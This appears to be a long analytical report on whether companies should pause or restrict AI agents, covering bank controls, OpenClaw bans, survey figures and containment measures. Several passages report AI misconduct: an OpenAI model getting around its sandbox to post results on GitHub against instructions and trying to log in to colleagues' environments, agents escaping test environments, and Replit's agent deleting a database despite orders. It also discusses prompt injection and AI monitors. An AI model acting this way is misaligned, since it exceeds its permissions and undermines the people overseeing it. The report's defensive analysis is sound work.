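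Many workers ignored such bans. *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work* (Salesforce, 2023) reports a survey of more than 14,000 workers, in which 40 per cent of those who used generative AI at work had used a tool their employer had banned. That figure leaves out everyone who stopped using AI because of a ban, so it cannot show whether bans increased the total risk.

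For that to happen, unapproved use has to be much more dangerous than the approved use it replaces. Let *s* be the share of users who continue after a halt, and *r* the expected loss from an unapproved user divided by that from an approved one. The halt raises the total risk only if

*s* × *r* > 1.

If 40 per cent of people keep using agents during a pause, the pause increases total risk only if unapproved use is more than 2.5 times as risky as approved use, and if 10 per cent do, only if it is more than ten times as risky. Either ratio is possible when people use personal accounts that keep no company logs, but nobody has measured the ratio for agents.

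Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports figures from the security company Netskope, in which 8,752 of every 10,000 alerts concerned workers copying sensitive data into AI systems. Another 924 concerned AI passing company data to people or agents without authority to see it, and that number was rising sharply. The figures do not compare companies that banned AI with those that allowed it, and Netskope sells tools to detect both problems.

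Staff also need more access to run an agent than to use a chatbot, which requires only a browser. A clerk who wanted to run an invoice agent secretly would have to connect it to the purchasing and finance systems, which her login might not allow. A programmer can more easily run a coding agent on a laptop with existing credentials. The shadow AI argument is therefore quite strong against a broad ban on personal tools, but weaker against halting an agent that only the IT department can connect. After a halt, a company can look for traffic to AI services and for new, unregistered credentials, and if it finds little of either, the argument does not apply there.

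### Attackers that use agents

Warnings from US agencies in late 2026 gave opponents of a pause a new argument. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals were carrying out attacks with ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to test networks for weaknesses. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet.

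CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about ARTEX and similar programs, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. The agency said it had responded to numerous incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but gave no total (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). The next day, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, the bureau's six-step approach to preparing for attacks (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

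One argument against a pause is that attackers work at machine speed and people cannot, so defenders need agents too and will fall behind if they pause. John Harmon of the software company Elastic told MeriTalk that "Attackers are automating, so cyber defenders must too." He cited Elastic's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, advising companies to "Give your security team an agent" without waiting for a company-wide rollout. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen defences before advanced attack capabilities spread.

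The best reply is CISA's own advice, because a company can follow its main recommendations without an agent. The agency said that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) lists CISA's main recommendations, including exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates, using login methods that resist phishing, and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told Zurier that companies cannot put defensive AI on a broken foundation and expect resilience.

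Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but agents can now examine any company's forgotten websites, old interfaces and code history with little effort. He recommends "defensive minimalism", in which a company keeps only the plug-ins, long-lived credentials and supplier connections it can justify. Business agents bring their own credentials and connections, so by his reasoning faster attackers are a reason to switch off the agents a company does not need.

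He also points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a live system offline can still take an hour. An agent that detects intrusions faster does not shorten that hour. CISA therefore urges organisations to name in advance the people who may contain an attack, a recommendation Eddy (2026) also highlights in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

Defensive AI can still be useful, and it helped Hugging Face detect the July intrusion. But when the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work, and Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, according to Information Age. A security team that has never used such tools would have to sort out problems like this in the middle of an attack.

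In its SC Media commentary, the training company SimSpace objects that untested agents with access to live code and configurations create new weaknesses. Almost 80 per cent of security leaders in its survey had high confidence in their agentic defences, but teams of similar maturity scored only 30 per cent for readiness in its simulations. SimSpace sells such simulations, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Brockman's advice was more careful than the slogan suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants organisations to begin with read-only scans and alert reviews, and to leave high-impact decisions to people.

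Attackers' speed is thus a reason to exempt some security agents from a pause, but not to keep an invoice agent running. Elastic's eight-minute figure measures how fast attackers move and does not show whether agents help defenders. Testing that would require comparing how long similar teams take to contain the same attack with and without agents.

### Losing ground to competitors

Executives also fear that rivals will not pause. Gartner (2026) reports that AI-driven competitive displacement entered the top five emerging risks in its survey for the third quarter of 2026, along with miscalculation of AI strategy. The ranking reflects fears, and the McKinsey survey suggests that few firms can yet show large gains from AI that a rival might miss by pausing.

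In *AI and banking*, S&P Global expected the financial and competitive positions of the banks it rates to diverge within three to five years, as some used AI and managed its risks better than others. AI had not yet affected banks' credit quality, however, and S&P Global warned that hype could lead to poor investments.

Some evidence suggests that late adopters lose ground in the long run. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers and found that firms tended to become less productive when they first adopted AI, but that early adopters later grew faster. The early adopters may have been better run to begin with. The study also covers industrial AI from before the spread of language-model agents, and the gains took years to appear, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a delay of a few months.

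A short pause does lasting damage only if a rival gains something during it that the rival can keep. A software company might lose customers to a competitor that releases a product first. The manufacturer in the earlier example would lose about $300,000 from a three-month pause and probably nothing more, because its customers do not see how it pays its suppliers. It might recover some of that money by adopting a better tool afterwards. Researchers could test the argument by comparing how profits and market shares changed at similar companies that adopted agents at different times, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

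### Learning through use

Another argument against a pause is that companies learn to control agents by running them. If that is true, a company that halts will be no better prepared when it starts again. OpenAI's advice to expand automation gradually fits this view, since each stage gives staff experience before the next.

But companies can also learn from one another. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* argues that no company can discover every failure through its own agents, and that many failures will recur because companies use similar models and systems. It proposes that companies record what an agent read, what it did and which safeguards failed, and share this in a common format, anonymously if necessary. NASA has run a similar confidential reporting system for aviation for decades. During a pause, the manufacturer could use such reports to check whether its own agent has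 the same weakness.

Simulation is another substitute. Patrick Oathout of Scale AI, which tests agents for other companies, told IT Brew that his team first lists about 15 categories of harm and writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. After automated tests, people act as careless users, trolls and hackers. The manufacturer could send its agent doctored invoices in a sandbox, and would learn more about prompt injection than from months of processing genuine ones.

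Shared reports and simulation will not reveal every permission that a company has set wrongly or every unusual practice of its suppliers. Some live use is probably necessary, but the agent does not need to be able to make payments. The argument for limited pilots would be stronger if companies that ran them later had fewer incidents per agent than companies that had prepared through shared reports and simulation.

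### Who gains from each answer

Nearly all the executives in this debate have a commercial interest in one answer. Elastic, which offers AI tools for security teams, recommends automation, while Keeper, which sells control over privileged accounts, recommends tighter access. OpenAI sells the agents it wants defenders to adopt. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urges companies and governments to strengthen their defences together. Its signatories include dozens of AI and security vendors, as well as banks, manufacturers and Hugging Face. Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 told ITWeb that headlines about Hugging Face had brought his firm requests for AI-powered penetration tests.

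Caution can also be profitable. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, cited "rogue agents". A bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, which is a real security problem. But such agents could also automatically move money from current accounts that pay about 0.1 per cent to alternatives that pay 3.3 to 5 per cent, which could cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate. Meanwhile, Business Standard reports that all major US banks use agents in their own operations.

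OpenAI's advice that companies start with read-only scans deserves more weight because OpenAI would probably sell more if they automated their defences at once.

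## What organisations that halted or cut back agents did

US banks, technology companies and Chinese state bodies limited their use of AI agents in 2026, mostly without giving them up. Their decisions can be compared on five points: what triggered the pause, what it covered, who made the decision, what replaced the agent's work, and what evidence would allow the agent to return.

If the manufacturer's invoice agent made a wrong payment, for instance, the finance director might halt every agent that can move money and have clerks pay suppliers in the meantime. She might let the agents return once engineers had corrected their permissions and each agent had processed 500 test invoices without a wrong payment. By the rule of three, an error rate as high as 0.6 per cent would still be compatible with that record, so she would have to decide whether 500 was enough.

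### US banks and their own agents

On 23 November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on agents they had developed themselves. They were responding to incidents at other organisations, and no bank had suffered one like the Hugging Face break-in. Several banks set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions, look for similar weaknesses in the banks' own systems, and recommend protections. Any company can do such a review without halting its agents, because the work requires only the published accounts and some of its engineers' time.

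The report relied on unnamed banking and industry sources and did not identify the banks that had made changes. The full text in Hindustan Times gives the number of sources for most measures.

| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and improving the bank's ability to spot and stop harmful activity | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
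| Testing, reinforcing or extending access controls, some of which already existed | Three |
| Bringing agents into the bank's existing system for managing identities and access | Two |
| Restricting agents' credentials and activities, and isolating test environments from daily banking systems | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach | One |
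| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Recording which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved | One |
| Testing backup processes for work that agents do | One |

These counts do not show how common each measure is, because four sources could all know about the same bank while one source could know about many. Banks were "reviewing" kill switches and "studying" how to detect borrowed credentials, so even four sources do not establish that either control was working.

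The sources described banks restricting their agents rather than pausing them. All the major US banks continued to use agents, in areas such as payments and wealth management. The closest thing to a halt was the "chilling effect" that one source said the Hugging Face incident had on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. The same source said the incident had prompted tighter limits on internal agents' credentials, activities and systems. A bank could have tightened those limits without postponing any model, and the source gave no number of postponed projects. This is thin evidence that banks slowed their adoption, but there is better evidence that they restricted the agents they already had.

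According to a single source, banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt that work. If a bank switched off its fraud-detection agent with nothing to replace it, the extra fraud could cost more than the agent's errors. A kill switch is therefore of limited use to a bank that has no other way to do the work.

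It is unclear who at the banks made these decisions, or what would persuade them to relax the limits. Passing a test before launch may not be enough. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist formerly at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told Reuters that after deployment agents can behave in ways that testing and validation did not reveal. He said banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents in use.

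### Outside agents in customers' accounts

These controls are separate from the banks' restrictions on agents that customers use to log in to their accounts. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported those restrictions on 23 October. Besides JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked such agents, according to *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026).

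Jamie Dimon said on JPMorgan's third-quarter earnings call that the bank would not allow "just any outside agent" in, because that was too risky for clients and for JPMorgan. His wording does not rule out agents that the bank has approved.

Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for proving identity online, told Daly that banks were right to limit or block agents without verifiable credentials. Such credentials would show who had authorised an agent and what it was allowed to do. Banks might lift their blocks once agents have them, but that is probably far off, because the alliance and other standards bodies are still working on a common system and the US government has left digital identity to the states.

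The October block on customers' agents is poor evidence that banks were slowing their own use of agents. The two decisions are easy to confuse because the same banks appear in both stories, but blocking customers' agents does not change what a bank's own loan-processing agent can access. Tighter limits on that agent would also not stop an outside one from logging in with a customer's password.

### OpenAI's suspension of a long-running model

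OpenAI came closer to a complete pause when it suspended a research model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use and then saw failures that existing tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, its internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model got around its sandbox's restrictions to submit them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but that could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

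Because of this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It made four changes before restoring access:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

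OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is a better basis for resuming than a fixed waiting period, because it tests the fault that caused the pause. But OpenAI did not say how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. It also acknowledged that the model might not attempt the same action on every replay, so an uneventful run could be luck. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by running each situation many times, with and without the safeguards, and publishing how often the action went through in each case.

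OpenAI's idea of low severity may not suit an ordinary company either. In one missed case, a model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. In another, the model issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. If the invoice agent tried to log in to colleagues' machines, the manufacturer would probably want to keep it switched off.

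Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has not said whether it used this procedure for the July case or what replaced the model's work. The model was a research system in limited use, so pausing it was probably much easier than switching off a bank's fraud detection.

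OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day its staff linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Its new monitor covered staff sessions with a long-running model, but not the cyber evaluation that led to the break-in. A company that fixes the controls in one department after a problem there should check whether agents elsewhere still run without them.

OpenAI concludes that limited deployment is necessary because no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. The case partly supports this, since staff use revealed faults that earlier tests had missed. But the GitHub submission shows that even limited use can have permanent effects outside the company.

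### Deciding when work can resume

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in August 2026. The pauses are part of the debate about frontier development, but the two companies' conditions for resuming could also work for organisations that deploy agents.

OpenAI assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, and many stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The strictest controls applied to work on Astra and other cyber-related workloads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that Astra might reach the level of cyber ability that the company classes as critical.

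OpenAI and Anthropic also added ways to stop work automatically. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic followed OpenAI in arranging for METR to review its incidents.

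Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad-hoc decisions". He was criticising frontier laboratories, but deployers face a similar problem. Managers who set the condition for resuming only after a pause has started costing money may choose one that the agent already meets.

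Approving workloads one at a time would suit a company with many agents. If the manufacturer halted ten agents after discovering that they shared one powerful credential, it could restart each one once it had its own, narrower credential, beginning with the agent it needs most. A single restart date would either keep repaired agents idle or bring unrepaired ones back too early.

Approval also needs to expire when the agent changes. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls when it updates a model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or gives an agent a broader mandate. He would scale each review to the risk of the change.

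### Bans on OpenClaw

Some organisations restricted one product, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read information on a computer and operate its mouse and keyboard. Financial News (2026) reported in February that three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had told staff they were restricting its use. Kakao said its notice covered the internal network and work devices and was meant to protect the company's information assets.

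CloudOne Digital, a smaller company, was more explicit about its reasons. Its *Company-Wide Security Alert* prohibits OpenClaw and related tools on any company device with immediate effect. It explains that such tools can connect to email, change files, execute commands and install extensions. These abilities also make agents useful, so the objection would apply to many other agents that staff install themselves.

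China's much broader restrictions followed in March. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that the ban extended to some employees' personal phones if they used the company's network. Several organisations had to tell their superiors about existing installations, which would then be checked for security and possibly removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026).

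The duty to report matters because a ban on new installations would leave existing ones running. But staff who installed the agent without permission might hide it for fear of punishment. A company that wants a complete list could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an installation by a certain date.

The Chinese authorities did not reject agents in general. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published guidance on using OpenClaw securely. The central bank separately warned about AI in the financial sector.

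Later events in South Korea also look more like a choice between tools than a retreat from agents. By June, Naver had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its entire engineering unit, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic opens a Seoul office as Claude spreads through Korean giants* (2026). Claw Times reports that Kakao announced on 1 May that its PlayMCP platform, which connects AI agents to other services, would work with OpenClaw. This does not mean Kakao had lifted its ban for staff. A company can reasonably let customers connect an agent to selected services while keeping the same agent off employees' laptops, where it could reach confidential files.

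Both of these later reports come from minor outlets, and neither shows that the ban led to the later decision. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite the warnings. That growth could have come entirely from people outside the companies that banned it, so it does not show that employees ignored the bans.

The table compares the cases by the five parts of a pause. "Unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

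| Case | Trigger | Scope | Who decided | Substitute | Evidence for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, own agents | Incidents at AI companies | Access, credentials and working time | Unclear | Backup processes under test | Unclear |
| US banks, outside agents | Difficulty telling whether a customer authorised an action | Other companies' agents in customer accounts | Each bank | Customers act for themselves | Possibly verifiable credentials |
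| OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Internal use of one model | OpenAI; exact procedure unclear | Unclear | Replay of earlier failures with new safeguards |
| South Korean companies, OpenClaw | Concern about company information | One agent on company networks and devices | Each company | Naver later adopted another agent | Unclear |
| Chinese state bodies, OpenClaw | Security concerns during rapid adoption | One agent on office devices, and some personal phones | Government authorities | Unclear | Security checks on existing installations |

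### How many companies have cut back

The individual cases do not show how common cutbacks are. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security* reports that 76 per cent of organisations in a survey by the security company Aikido had to "stop, restrict, or roll back AI projects" in the past year. The headline mentions only halting, but the 76 per cent would also include a company that had restricted one tool and stopped nothing.

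Aikido's original wording is broader still. *State of AI in Pentesting* reports that 76 per cent had intervened to stop, restrict or roll back "AI-driven behavior". That would include a company that switched off an agent for good, one that prevented a chatbot from answering legal questions, and one that reversed a single change by a coding assistant, which may take a programmer a few minutes. The share of companies that halted an agent could therefore be anywhere from zero to 76 per cent.

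Elsewhere, Aikido describes research with 400 security chiefs and engineering leaders. This appears to be the same survey, but the two accounts give different figures for the share of respondents who found test results outdated, so the sample size is uncertain.

ITPro also reports that the share was higher, at 98 per cent, among teams that release software several times a day. These teams may be careless, but they also have more occasions to intervene, just as a company with many agents has more chances of an incident.

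Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, reports that most of 250 senior security professionals surveyed in December 2025 appeared to be slowing agent projects, according to the security company Apono. The survey took place well before the Hugging Face incident, so some caution predates the break-ins that prompted the banks to act.

In a survey by Cobalt, which sells security testing, 61 per cent of security professionals wanted a "strategic pause" to adjust their defences to AI-driven threats, up from 48 per cent a year earlier. TechIntelPro reports that 97 per cent were nevertheless adding AI to their own software and services. Wanting a pause is weak evidence of what their companies did, since security staff rarely decide this alone. Some employers instead press staff to use AI. Mann and Holmes report in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to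 AI Usage* that Meta, for example, has tied employees' performance to their use of AI.

### What Gartner forecast

Press reports often cite two Gartner forecasts as evidence that companies will abandon agents. Both give a figure of about 40 per cent, but the figures measure different things.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". A project cancelled purely because of its cost would count, so the figure is not a forecast about security. The press release also cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll covered how much their organisations had invested in agents and does not directly support the prediction.

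In *Gartner*, Sbeglia Nin's headline describes cancelled projects as ones that "will fail". But a cancelled trial can be a success if the company learns cheaply that an agent is not worth buying. Some of the cancelled projects may not even involve agents, because Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI did. In the same press release, Gartner expected a third of business software applications to include agentic AI by 2028, so it was predicting many cancellations in a growing market.

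The second forecast, from May 2026, is more relevant to containment. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in live use. Demoting an agent presumably means moving it down Gartner's four levels of autonomy. At the highest level, an agent acts alone within set limits, and at the next, it needs a person's approval for every action. At the two lower levels, agents can only recommend actions or retrieve information. For example, the manufacturer could keep its invoice agent in use but demote it by requiring a clerk to approve every payment.

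TechRadar's opening sentence leaves out the demotions and describes as many as two in five enterprises being forced to decommission their agents. Identity Week counts agents instead of enterprises, reporting that 40 per cent of autonomous agents could face demotion. The two measures can differ greatly, because a company that demotes one of its 200 agents counts as a whole enterprise in Gartner's forecast but has cut back only 0.5 per cent of its agents.

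It is also unclear which enterprises Gartner's forecast covers. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders, and only 15 per cent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. If the forecast covers all enterprises, at least 40 per cent must first adopt such agents, which would require very rapid growth. If it covers only enterprises that already have them, far fewer could be affected. At the 2025 level, 40 per cent of that group would be at most 6 per cent of organisations.

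Gartner did not explain in its press release how it calculated the 40 per cent. Companies can use the forecast as a warning about a plausible problem, but not as a measured rate of withdrawal.

### Cutbacks over cost and weak results

Many companies cut back on AI for reasons that have little to do with containment. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*, Gartner's Anushree Verma says interest in putting agents and AI assistants into production grew in 2026, but deployments without tangible value will be hard to sustain. The article calls the result "pruning" rather than abandonment.

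General-purpose assistants seem especially likely to be withdrawn, because the few minutes they save each employee are hard to turn into profit. A tool for one job is easier to judge, because a company can compare how long the job took before and after adopting it. Withdrawing an assistant for this reason isn't evidence either way about whether it was dangerous.

One way to separate the reasons for cutting back an agent is by what would justify restoring it. A cheaper model could fix an agent that costs too much, and narrower permissions could fix one with access to the wrong database, but neither change would solve the other problem.

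Some cutbacks result from both security and cost. Suppose the invoice agent saves $10,000 of clerks' time a month and costs $5,000 to run. After a security scare, the manufacturer requires a clerk to check every payment, and the saving falls to $4,000. The agent now loses $1,000 a month, so the finance department cancels it. A survey would probably record this as a cost decision, although the agent was profitable until the company added the security check.

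Conversely, a company that cuts agents to save money may improve security by accident. Verma told ITPro that separate, improvised agents for single tasks were leading to "agent sprawl", in which a company accumulates more agents than it can manage. Each may have its own permissions, data access and owner. If the manufacturer retires an unused agent and revokes its credentials, it saves the running cost and leaves attackers one fewer account to steal. Much of the risk remains if it cancels the subscription but leaves the credentials active.

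## Limiting, stopping and reversing what an agent does

A company that keeps its agents running can limit what they can do, so that a mistake stays small. If an agent misbehaves anyway, the company has to notice, stop it and repair the damage. Each of these controls slows the work or costs money, and none works in every case. The manufacturer's invoice agent needs several of them at once because, although most of its work is harmless, it also makes payments that the company may never get back.

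### Sorting tasks by harm and reversibility

The manufacturer can start by listing the agent's tasks and asking how much harm a mistake in each one could cause and whether anyone could undo it.

| Task | Possible harm | Reversible? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and orders | A leak of prices or bank details | No, once the data has left the company | Access only to the accounts mailbox and open orders |
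| Matching invoices to orders | A wrong match that misleads a clerk | Yes, until someone pays | Spot checks |
| Asking a supplier for a missing order number | Confidential details in the email | No | A fixed form of words, sent only to addresses on the register |
| Paying a registered supplier up to $5,000 | A wrong payment | Sometimes, if the supplier is honest | A daily cap |
| Paying a larger sum | A large wrong payment | Sometimes, if the supplier is honest | A clerk's approval |
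| Changing a supplier's bank details | Repeated payments to a fraudster | The record, yes; the money, probably not | No permission at all |

Denying an agent permission to change suppliers' bank details barely slows the work, since suppliers rarely switch banks. Even a read-only agent needs limits on what it can see, because nobody can undo a leak.

Sorting can fail when two harmless tasks combine into a harmful one. If the agent could alter orders as well as pay invoices, it might raise the quantity on an order by mistake and then pay an invoice that matched the new figure. Each step would look correct on its own. Accountants have long assigned such tasks to different people, and for the same reason an agent that pays invoices should be able to read orders but not change them.

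### An identity of its own

Some companies let an agent work through an employee's account or give several agents the same key. TechVerda's *AI Agents* (2026), which summarises survey findings from VentureBeat, reports that 45.6 per cent of enterprises use shared keys. If the invoice agent shares a key with an agent that orders stationery, the manufacturer cannot cut off one without the other, and its logs may not show which agent made a payment.

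If an agent has its own identity, the company can set its permissions separately and revoke them without disturbing anyone else. A short-lived credential, such as a token that expires after 15 minutes, soon becomes useless to a thief who can't renew it, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft, which may take months.

Microsoft announced a product of this kind, Dynamic Permissions, on 19 October 2026. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, an agent starts with no standing permissions, receives only the access each task needs, and never gets more access than the employee using it has. The invoice agent might get permission to read one order and submit one payment, then lose it after finishing that invoice. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside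 enterprises* reports that Microsoft also says a company can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee. These are Microsoft's own claims and don't show how well the product works in practice.

Narrow permissions require someone to work out what each task needs, and an agent that meets an unforeseen case has to wait for a new permission. The agent also stops whenever the service that issues its credentials is down. Narrow permissions protect only partly against prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026).

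### Restricting the network

The invoice agent needs to contact only the accounts mailbox, the purchasing and finance software, and its language model. The manufacturer can put these destinations on an allowlist and have a monitored gateway block everything else. This makes it much harder for a misdirected agent to send supplier data to a stranger's server or attack another company.

OpenAI adopted strict limits on its models after an agent in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access in September 2026. It resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

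A company can also isolate an agent from the computer it runs on. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes two forms of isolation in Microsoft Execution Containers. Process isolation runs agent-written code in a separate environment with restricted access to files and the network. Session isolation keeps the agent away from the employee's desktop, clipboard and input devices.

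In July, Microsoft was still planning a stronger form, based on small virtual machines, for high-risk work such as processing sensitive data. Clubic reports that the containers became generally available in early October but does not mention the stronger form, so a company whose agent handles bank details should check whether it is ready.

An allowlist slows the agent down whenever it needs to reach a new destination. Suppose the manufacturer receives 1,000 invoices a month and has to download 50 of them from suppliers' websites. It must either approve each website or leave those invoices to a clerk.

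The list also does little to prevent errors through permitted channels. For example, an agent allowed to email suppliers could send them the wrong file. A permitted service may have its own route to the internet, as OpenAI's package store did, or staff may configure the network wrongly, as in Anthropic's evaluations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US guidance on agent incidents tells organisations to expect agents to find such mistakes often. The manufacturer can test its block from inside the agent's environment before the agent starts work and after every change to the network.

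### Checking permissions outside the model

An agent may not follow an instruction never to pay more than $5,000, because the instruction is only text that the model takes into account. Replit's agent deleted a live database despite being told not to make changes. The manufacturer can enforce the payment limit more reliably with a conventional program between the agent and the finance software.

The agent sends this program a request naming the supplier, order and amount. The program checks that the supplier and its bank account are on the register, that the order exists and hasn't already been paid, and that the amount is within both the order and the limit. It submits the payment only if all these checks pass, using a credential that the agent never receives. It applies the same rules however the agent phrases or justifies its request.

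The check takes a fraction of a second, but strict rules also reject legitimate invoices. If a supplier adds a small delivery charge, the amount no longer matches the order and a clerk has to look at it. The manufacturer could allow a difference of 2 per cent, but if invoices average $2,000, that permits overpayments averaging up to $40 each, or $40,000 across 1,000 invoices in a month. The rules also cover only problems that someone foresaw. They will pass an invoice for goods that never arrived unless the program checks the delivery record.

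Microsoft's October announcement includes a more flexible control that changes an agent's permissions as its behaviour changes. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) gives the example of an expense-claims agent that reads a document with planted instructions and attempts something unrelated to its work. The system is meant to detect this and can then let the agent read but not write, require approval for important actions, or stop it altogether. The manufacturer's agent could likewise keep matching invoices while a clerk took over the payments, which would disrupt less work than stopping the agent completely.

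Microsoft assigns part of this monitoring to other AI agents, which it calls Guardian Agents, while people set the policies and approval conditions. But The Indian Express reports that Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. If she is right, a company should also be cautious about the monitoring models, and keep fixed limits in place for the cases they misjudge.

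Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* notes that the US guidance favours several monitoring models, ideally from different families. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of harmful actions will get past both. But the second monitor may add nothing if both are built on the same model and miss the same actions.

### Human approval

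A clerk who approves all 1,000 payments a month at three minutes each spends 50 hours on it. If she approves only the 120 that involve a new supplier or more than $5,000, she spends six. Approving every step an agent takes would make even less sense than approving every payment. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests. If users had to approve each command, they would be interrupted nearly ten times per request on average.

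Approval prevents harm only if the person looks at what she is approving. Gartner (2026) warns that approvals can deteriorate under time pressure or fatigue and create a false sense of safety, but it gives no measurements. The share of code changes that received written comments fell at the company He and colleagues studied, which is consistent with Gartner's warning, although those reviewers were checking software, not payments.

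The manufacturer can measure this by planting wrong payments among the real ones and counting how many the clerk approves. The finance software would have to recognise the planted payments and hold them back. If she rejects all of 20, she could still be missing up to about 15 per cent, by the rule of three. If she rejects all of 60, the limit falls to 5 per cent. A clerk who knows about the test may become more careful, which would be useful but would also make the result look better.

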